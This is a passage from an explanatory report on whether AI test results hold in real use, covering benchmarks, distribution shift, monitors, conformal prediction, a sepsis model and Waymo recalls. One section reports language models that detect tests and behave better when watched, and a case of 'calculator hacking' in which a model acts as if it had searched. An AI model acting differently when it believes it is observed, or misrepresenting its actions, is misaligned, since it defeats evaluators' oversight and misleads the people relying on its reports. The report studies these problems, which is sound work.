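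Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that some present these as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. For a more realistic rate, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the requests in a public collection of conversations. The formula implies that the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and with a sexual-content request about once in 110. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match the formula. Even the corrected rates assume that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as real ones on the same topic.

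### Sampling from real use

A developer with records of real use can sample from those instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with what happened after release.

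When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for this method. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same.

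The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They mostly blame differences between the simulation's software and the released product's. Random sampling also needs enormous samples to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

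Testers can study rare cases more efficiently if they know how often each kind of case occurs in use. Suppose the robot's makers run 500 of their 1,000 trials on flooded roads, which make up 1% of real crossings. The robot fails 250 times there and twice in the 500 dry trials. The raw failure rate is 25.2%, but weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real crossings gives about 0.9%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's answers to a single prompt. The researchers sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer.

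Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in steps. To measure how often a model writes far too much, they start with random prompts, keep those that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of the first three thresholds and a fifth pass the last, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers. However, the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial random process.

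### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test at all. A prompt that produces a safe answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

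ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the ten highest test scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is and, if the points lie close to a straight line, extend the line to rarer prompts. In the invented example below, −ln p halves each time prompts become ten times rarer, so ψ follows a straight line. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 prompts, and the last two are forecasts.

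| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful answers. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would draw a harmful answer about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell-shaped curve.

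In most of these tests, p was the probability of one exact sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. More efficient estimates of p could help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecast. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things.

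A later test was less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but the researchers saw no trend with size.

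They explain how this can happen even when the test and later prompts come from the same source. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while 891 later prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Before relying on such a forecast, a developer could sort the test prompts into kinds and calculate the missing mass. If the missing mass is 5%, one in 20 later prompts will be of a kind that had no influence on the line.

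Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. This reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold in the password experiment, but only about 3-fold on the toxic prompts, where they used a gentler version of the training. A model trained this way might lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, where the score does not measure it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies and found no such leaks. They recommend testing any model trained this way with measurements that the training did not use.

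## Judging whether test results will hold in use

The robot's test results cover the streets and months in which its makers tested it. If the robot moves to another town, or is used in winter after summer trials, there may be a distribution shift between the trials and use. An evaluator's options for dealing with the shift depend on what has changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
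|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | The chance that the road is clear, given what the robot senses | More crossings after dark |
| How often each answer is correct (label shift) | What clear roads and busy roads look like | Heavier traffic, so fewer clear roads |
| The relation between inputs and correct answers (concept shift) | Possibly everything the robot senses | More cars hidden behind parked vans |

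The makers can check whether the inputs have changed by comparing pictures from the trials with pictures from use, without knowing any correct answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe this as difficult but possible. A change in how often the road is clear usually shows up too, because the share of pictures containing cars changes. The comparison may not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

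Suppose a car park opens an exit just behind the place where vans usually park. The road behind a van used to be clear 70% of the time and is now clear only 40%, but the view from the kerb is the same. If a robot always answers "clear" beside a van, its accuracy there would fall from 70% to 40%. The makers could collect a million pictures from the kerb and still not know which figure applied. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that, unless something links the old conditions to the new, more unlabelled inputs improve knowledge of the inputs but not of the answers.

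Unlabelled inputs can at least show how much of the robot's use is unfamiliar. Suppose the robot is right in 95% of decisions in tested conditions, and 20% of its decisions fall outside those conditions. Its overall accuracy is then between 76% (0.8 × 95%), if it gets all the untested decisions wrong, and 96%, if it gets them all right. Checking a random sample of decisions from the untested conditions would narrow this range, but running more trials in the tested ones would not.

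### What inputs alone cannot settle

Correct answers from new conditions can be slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have studied how far a developer can get without them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that has inputs and correct answers from one setting but only inputs from another, where it has to perform well. They examine three assumptions:

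- The inputs in the two settings are similar.
- Some single rule, among those the learner can choose from, makes few errors in both settings.
- Any given input has the same chance of each answer in both settings, as in covariate shift.

Two conditions together are enough for learning to succeed: the training inputs resemble the new ones, and a single rule works well on both. Covariate shift is a popular assumption, but combining it with only one of these conditions does not guarantee success. However many examples the learner has, there is a case in which it has at least an even chance of getting at least half of the new inputs wrong.

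The proof uses two possible worlds. They have the same inputs, and the same answers in the old setting, but opposite answers to every input in the new one. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart. A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs in the new setting in one world is wrong on 90% in the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

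Inputs in two settings can be similar and obey covariate shift even though every answer in one setting differs from every answer in the other. In one example by Ben-David and colleagues, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The old setting contains only the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always 0, and the new one contains only the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. No point occurs in both settings, so no input changes its answer. Street pictures have the same problem, since two pictures with 1.8 million numbers each are almost never identical. The assumption that the same picture always has the same answer is therefore nearly useless unless the makers also assume something about pictures that are merely similar.

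An earlier result, which the paper uses, shows what each of the other two assumptions contributes:

error in use ≤ error in tests + d + λ

Here d measures how much the inputs differ in ways that matter to the available rules. It is the largest difference between the two settings in how often any two of those rules disagree. λ is the lowest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule could achieve. If d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, a robot's detector that misjudges 5% of test pictures will misjudge at most 19% of pictures in use. The makers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures. But as *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, λ generally can't be estimated without correct answers from the new setting, so the makers have to argue for its value from what they know about streets.

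Garg and colleagues prove that measuring a classifier's accuracy in a new setting is, in general, as hard as improving the classifier. An evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there from the data only if the evaluator's assumptions determine the probability of each answer for every new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier.

They also show that different assumptions can give different answers from the same data. In a simple version of their example, the robot sorts pictures into those that look clear and those that look busy, and answers accordingly. In 1,000 test crossings it is right 90% of the time:

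| | Looks clear | Looks busy |
|---|---|---|
| Road is clear | 810 | 90 |
| Road is not clear | 10 | 90 |

In a new town, only half of the pictures look clear, compared with 82% in the tests. If this is covariate shift, the robot still correctly judges 98.8% of the pictures that look clear and 50% of those that look busy, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to about 74%. If it is label shift, 90% of clear roads still look clear and 90% of other roads still look busy, so its accuracy is still 90%. Both explanations fit the pictures perfectly, so the makers could choose between them only by checking some answers or by finding out why the pictures had changed, for example from traffic counts.

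### Reweighting test results

When the makers have good reason to assume covariate shift, they can reweight their test results to match the conditions of use, as they did for flooded roads. Each test case gets the weight

share of such cases in use ÷ share of such cases in tests

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test decisions were in daylight, where the robot was right 97% of the time, and 100 were at night, where it was right 80% of the time. Its accuracy in the tests was 95.3%. In winter, half of its crossings will be at night, so each daylight case gets a weight of 0.56 and each night case a weight of 5. Its estimated accuracy in winter is then 88.5%. The typical error rises from about 0.7 percentage points to 2, because the winter estimate depends heavily on only 100 night cases.

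Suppose that 10% of winter crossings will be in snow, with the rest split equally between day and night. The tests included no snow, so the weight for snow would be 0.10 divided by zero. A program that reweights only the cases it has would leave out snow and still report 88.5%. Accuracy could be anywhere between about 80% and 90%, depending on how well the robot performs in snow.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* illustrates how coverage matters. Researchers took models that predict readmission to intensive care and exchanged them among three Dutch hospitals. At the Maasstad hospital, a model trained at the OLVG hospital did almost as well as Maasstad's own, scoring 0.3 points lower on a 100-point scale. At OLVG, the Maasstad model scored 5.0 points lower than the local one. The researchers suggest that OLVG's patients include people like Maasstad's, which would explain why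 OLVG's model transferred better than Maasstad's.

Reweighting the training data can increase error if the relation between inputs and answers has also changed. Ben-David and colleagues describe two cases with the same training data and the same new inputs. Reweighting reduces the learner's error from 100% to almost zero in one case and raises it from almost zero to 100% in the other.

Another approach uses the system's own confidence. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the share the system gets right. They then estimate the system's accuracy in use as the share of new cases above that threshold. If the robot is right in 95% of tests and its confidence is above 0.8 in 95% of them, the threshold is 0.8. If its confidence is above 0.8 in only 85% of new cases, its estimated accuracy is 85%. In their experiments, these estimates were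 two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, but they stress that the method must fail for some kinds of shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises such methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may become biased when conditions change. The robot would be just as confident beside the van with the new car-park exit behind it, so the estimate would not fall.

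### Equal scores, different cues

Two systems with the same test score may perform differently in new conditions. Suppose developers train two vehicle detectors on the same summer pictures. One relies on the shapes of vehicles and the other on the dark shadows beneath them. Both do well on sunny days, but only the first works in cloudy weather. Testing on summer pictures can't reveal this difference, and which detector the training produces may depend on chance.

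D'Amour, Heller and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. (An underspecified task, by contrast, is one with incomplete instructions.) They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

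The researchers found the same problem in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the system varied more in performance on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. The new camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but chance was unlikely to explain the greater variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified training from cases in which relying on the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data. One skin-cancer model relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so a model retrained on the same pictures would probably use them again. When training is underspecified, the same data can produce a good model or a bad one, so a developer can train several and choose between them with stress tests. These might score subgroups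 separately, use data from a new source, or change one feature of an input to see whether the output changes. For example, the robot's makers could edit the shadows out of some pictures.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) report larger differences. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, again varying only the random numbers. The models' final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using problems whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical model was 89% accurate on new problems of that kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on problems that mixed the two groups.

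Training loss was a poor way to select a model. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on mixed problems. The cause seems to be how each model represents the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, the poor models' accuracy on mixed problems rose to 28% and 27%, but copying its outputs left them at about 7%. Copying internal representations also worked in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and the main experiment uses an artificial world, so the size of the variation may not carry over to commercial models.

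Developers rarely train a large commercial model many times, but outsiders can compare different models with similar scores. Gu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using medical multiple-choice questions that include images. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored 84.8%. Without the images, Gemini fell to 74.9% and o3 only to 82.7%. A hospital choosing between them by score would not have known that Gemini depended on the images far more. These models are now over a year old, and they differed in much more than the random numbers used in training, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones.

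### A sepsis model outside its original hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when a prediction system moves to a new setting. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually measure such models by AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

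Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, searched for every independent test of Epic's prediction models published between January 2018 and August 2025. For the sepsis model, they combined three studies covering 922,754 patients at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% range 0.61 to 0.70). Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

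The drop may have causes other than the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the original model suffered from using antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the order is a cue like the ink marks on skin lesions. They also mention that the model's predictions had been compared with non-clinical outcome labels. Some of the drop may therefore come from a stricter definition of the correct answer.

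In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had already adjusted it. They recorded its scores as it ran, instead of calculating them later from old records. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. Performance therefore need not fall in use, at least for a better model with local adjustment.

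The model had a good AUROC, but its scores didn't mean the same thing at every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could use a threshold of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60%, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The study also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, so it did not measure how well the model would warn doctors of such early cases.

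### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. The difference between testing and use is then the test itself, so a tester can't easily reproduce the conditions of use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 of which came from tests. AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest commercial model scored higher than its older ones.

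Part of this may reflect the choice of material, because the tests included many short questions and the real cases included many coding sessions. A model could do fairly well by telling one type of task from another. A model that can recognise a test when asked also won't necessarily think about it unprompted, though it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only such mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

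*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes detecting a test from behaving differently because of it. The best evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from experiments that directly alter that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who made models more or less aware of tests by altering their internal activity. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. In other experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions.

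A model may look safer in a test than it is because it behaves well when it expects someone to check, or more dangerous because it behaves badly when it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In Anthropic's security exercises, models that had been told they were in a simulation explained away signs that they were attacking real companies.

Suppose the robot's makers send its language model 1,000 invented messages to see whether it asks before opening a customer's gate. It recognises 900 as tests and asks every time. It takes the other 100 for real messages and opens the gate without asking in four of them. The measured failure rate is 0.4%. If the model treats customers' messages like the 100 it took for real, the rate in use is about 4%, or anywhere from about 1% to 10% allowing for chance. This is reweighting again, and it assumes the 100 messages are otherwise typical of real ones.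 If the model had recognised all 1,000 as tests, the makers would have had no cases to reweight, as with snow.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easily models can recognise their tests as tests, and report the result beside the safety scores. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

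Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, should make a test harder for a model to recognise, though the replays may still contain clues. In an *EvalDetectBench* experiment that replaced up to the last nine messages of real sessions with new ones, models still judged sessions begun with a Claude model as more like real use than those begun with GPT or Gemini models. The robot's makers could replay real customers' messages to their language model, but they should still check how many of the replays the model judges to be tests.

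## Monitoring and restricting a system in use

Tests can't reproduce every condition of use, so the robot's makers also have to watch the robot while it works. A monitor is a component that watches a system in use and signals when an assumption or limit seems to be broken. It helps only if the system can then do something safe. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally runs the machine and a verified safe controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Engineers can then use a learned controller that is too complicated to verify, as long as the monitor signals in time and the safe controller can still prevent harm.

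### Choosing a fallback that works in time

To design a monitor, the makers choose an assumption to watch, a signal that shows whether it is true, a threshold for the signal and a fallback. They then check that the robot has enough time:

time to notice + time to complete the fallback ≤ time until harm

A monitor for the assumption that the robot crosses in five seconds could use wheel speed as its signal and 1.2 metres per second as its threshold, since a crossing at that speed still takes less than six seconds. Stopping, the obvious fallback, could leave the robot in the middle of the road, in the path of any vehicle that arrives seven seconds after the robot left the kerb.

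Suppose the near half of the road is dry and the far half is under water. The robot reaches the water after 2.5 seconds and slows to half a metre per second. The monitor takes a moment to distinguish water from a bump, and the robot then takes half a second to reverse.

| Fallback | Off the road, if noticing takes 0.5 seconds | Off the road, if noticing takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Never | Never |
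| Carry on | After 9.5 seconds | After 9.5 seconds |
| Turn back | After 6.5 seconds | After 7.5 seconds |

With the faster monitor, the robot can turn back safely with half a second to spare, provided nobody has stepped into the road behind it. No fallback is safe with the slower monitor. The makers would do better to measure the water from the kerb, where the robot can wait, although even there it might block the pavement for someone in a wheelchair.

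Some systems request help from a person, who can be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one such error in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

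The car had stopped in time and sent a sensible question, so the failure was in the fallback. A wrong "No" is much more dangerous here than a wrong "Yes", so one remedy would be to require two assistants to agree before the car moves. This would help less if both were looking at the same unclear video.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and changing the threshold usually makes one error less common and the other more common. Suppose the makers compare three ways to detect floods from the kerb. They test each on the same 10,000 crossings, 100 of which are flooded.

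| Monitor | Floods missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, low threshold | 5 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 9% |
| Camera, high threshold | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 41% |
| Water probe | 2 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 83% |

If the robot fails on half of the flooded roads it enters, the low camera threshold leaves two or three failures and the high one leaves 15. But the low threshold keeps the robot waiting needlessly at one dry kerb in ten. A person who has to review alarms that are false 91% of the time may start to dismiss them without looking. The probe does better on both failures and false alarms, so the makers would gain more from buying one than from adjusting the camera's threshold.

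Most false alarms come from dry roads because dry roads are so common. In a town where a tenth of crossings were flooded, the low camera threshold would produce the same rates of missed floods and false alarms, but about half of its alarms would be correct. Someone comparing monitors should therefore ask for the two error rates and the share of real crossings that are flooded. The makers should also measure how long each monitor takes to raise an alarm, because an accurate alarm can come too late.

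### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Wheel speed and water depth are useful signals because the makers know which conditions they are looking for. To catch conditions nobody has listed, engineers can use what is usually called an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. It might compare the robot's view with its training pictures and raise an alarm if none is similar enough. The makers can set the threshold so that only 5% of familiar views cause an alarm, but without examples of unfamiliar views, they can't calculate how many the detector will miss.

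Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study the limits of such detectors in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They ask when a method that learns only from familiar inputs can get close to the best available detector, given enough data. A necessary condition is that, for every proportion α of unfamiliar inputs,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

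In other words, a single detector must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. This is impossible if the two kinds overlap. Suppose the robot trained on wet roads but never on flooded ones, and a fifth of the pictures of each look identical. A detector that accepts these pictures makes no errors on wet roads but misses 20% of floods, while one that rejects them catches every flood but raises false alarms on 20% of wet roads. The lowest possible error on each kind alone is therefore zero, but if half of the pictures show floods, any detector will have an error of at least 10% overall. Which detector is better depends on how common floods are, and the robot can't learn that from training pictures without floods.

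Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the available detectors are not flexible enough. They also find practical settings in which it is possible, for example when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the detectors are flexible enough. Their results show that a claim to detect anything unfamiliar needs assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs look like, but they don't show that detectors are useless in practice.

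Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous. A brass band might trigger an alarm even though the robot would wait for it anyway. The parked van still looks familiar when there is a new car-park exit behind it, so it might not trigger one. The makers should therefore check how often alarms coincide with wrong decisions, as well as with unfamiliar images.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also show its uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. Suppose the robot's detector assigns probabilities to "clear", "car" and "bicycle". The makers take 99 recorded crossings with known answers and score each one:

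score = 1 − the probability that the detector gave to the right answer

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new crossing includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. With a clear view, the detector might give "clear" a probability of 96%, so the set contains only that answer. Beside a van, it might give 60% to "clear", 30% to "car" and 10% to "bicycle", so the set contains "clear" and "car". The robot crosses only if "clear" is the sole answer in the set.

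This works because, if the same conditions produced the new crossing and the 99 recorded ones, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This is true even if the detector's probabilities are poor, although a poor detector usually produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over the recordings the makers might have collected. With only 99 recordings, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

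Higher rates require more data. For a 99.9% rate, the makers need at least 999 recorded crossings. If they have exactly 999, the threshold is the worst score among them, and the sets may then include "car" so often that the robot rarely crosses.

A good average can also hide poor results in the cases that matter most. Suppose nine tenths of crossings have a clear view, and the set contains the right answer in 95% of those but in only 45% of crossings beside a van. The overall rate is

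0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds on average, but at crossings beside vans the set leaves out the right answer more than half the time. The makers can calculate a separate threshold for van crossings, so that the set includes the right answer in 90% of those too, on average. This requires enough recorded van crossings, and it helps only with the groups the makers thought to separate. The guarantee can also fail under a distribution shift, when new crossings no longer resemble the recorded ones.

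Zheng and colleagues suggest conformal limits that vary with the machine's state as one way to describe a detector's errors to the components that depend on it. They also want components to report "unknown" when an observation is missing or too uncertain, so a planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. According to NHTSA's recall file, Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known incident on 22 September 2025. Its engineers noticed the incidents becoming more frequent, found the cause in October and finished installing the fix on 17 November. During those eight weeks, Waymo's cars received all 12 of the citations the company reported.

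In December, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The incident in which the remote assistant answered "No" happened the following month.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had counted came after the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

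These facts show that cars kept passing school buses after a repair that Waymo had considered sufficient, but the fix may still have helped. Waymo had put the faulty release into wide use in mid-September 2025, so the fault was common for only about two months before the fix was complete. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 21 in nine later school months, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than three quarters. The later incidents could also have had different causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants.

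The lack of citations since March is encouraging but hard to interpret. A citation requires someone to record the incident and someone to issue the ticket, and not every bus has cameras on its stop arms, as the one in Austin did. Schools also close for the summer, so the cars encounter fewer school buses. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car waited, calculated from the cars' logs and checked by someone outside the company.

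### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's difficulties on freeways (motorways) led to several rounds of restrictions and repairs. The main sources for the events below are NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
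|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars passed closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June | None listed | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
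| 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 incidents | California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November |
| 6 November | A car tried to get past police who were slowing freeway traffic | This contributed to California's decision |
| 19 November | None listed | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be in one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permits, called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department told KQED, for the report *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

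Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), also from Reuters, Waymo is still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Waymo also points to its low rate of injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers, but the published comparison covers surface streets, so it is little help in judging how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

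The other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This resembles the robot's problem with the parked van, except that the car already had the information it needed. A sensible rule would be to keep obeying the last signal until a new one replaces it, though the rule must also cover cases where the officer has left. Waymo finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

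### What a restriction achieves

A restriction can protect people before engineers understand the fault. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways at once, while a software fix for closed lanes might take months. This works well for freeways because they are mapped and easy to avoid. Flooded roads are harder to exclude. Waymo's restrictions after the April flood depend partly on the weather, so they can fail when the forecast is wrong.

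The fault remains, and Waymo's cars in California still drive on surface streets, which also have cones, closed lanes and officers directing traffic. The cars drive more slowly there, which reduces the harm from a mistake but doesn't make one less likely. Trips that used to take the freeway may also move to surface streets, where there are more pedestrians.

Restricting a system also stops its use from producing evidence about the excluded conditions. Waymo can't use months of avoiding freeways as evidence that its cars handle closed freeway lanes. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will keep testing with trained specialists. These tests can supply some of the missing evidence, as long as Waymo counts every time a specialist had to intervene.

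The number of closures the cars meet matters more than the number of days that pass. Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the June update, and the incidents that Rivers reports began more than three months later. A few weeks without incidents are weak evidence if the cars met few closed lanes. If they had met 300 separate closures and handled every one correctly, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 1% per closure.

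The closures have to be separate because all the cars use similar software. Three cars entered the same construction closure on 5 November, which is closer to one failure than to three. An operator can also use this similarity to prevent repeat mistakes, by marking a closed lane on every other car's map after one car has entered it by mistake.

### Updating earlier claims

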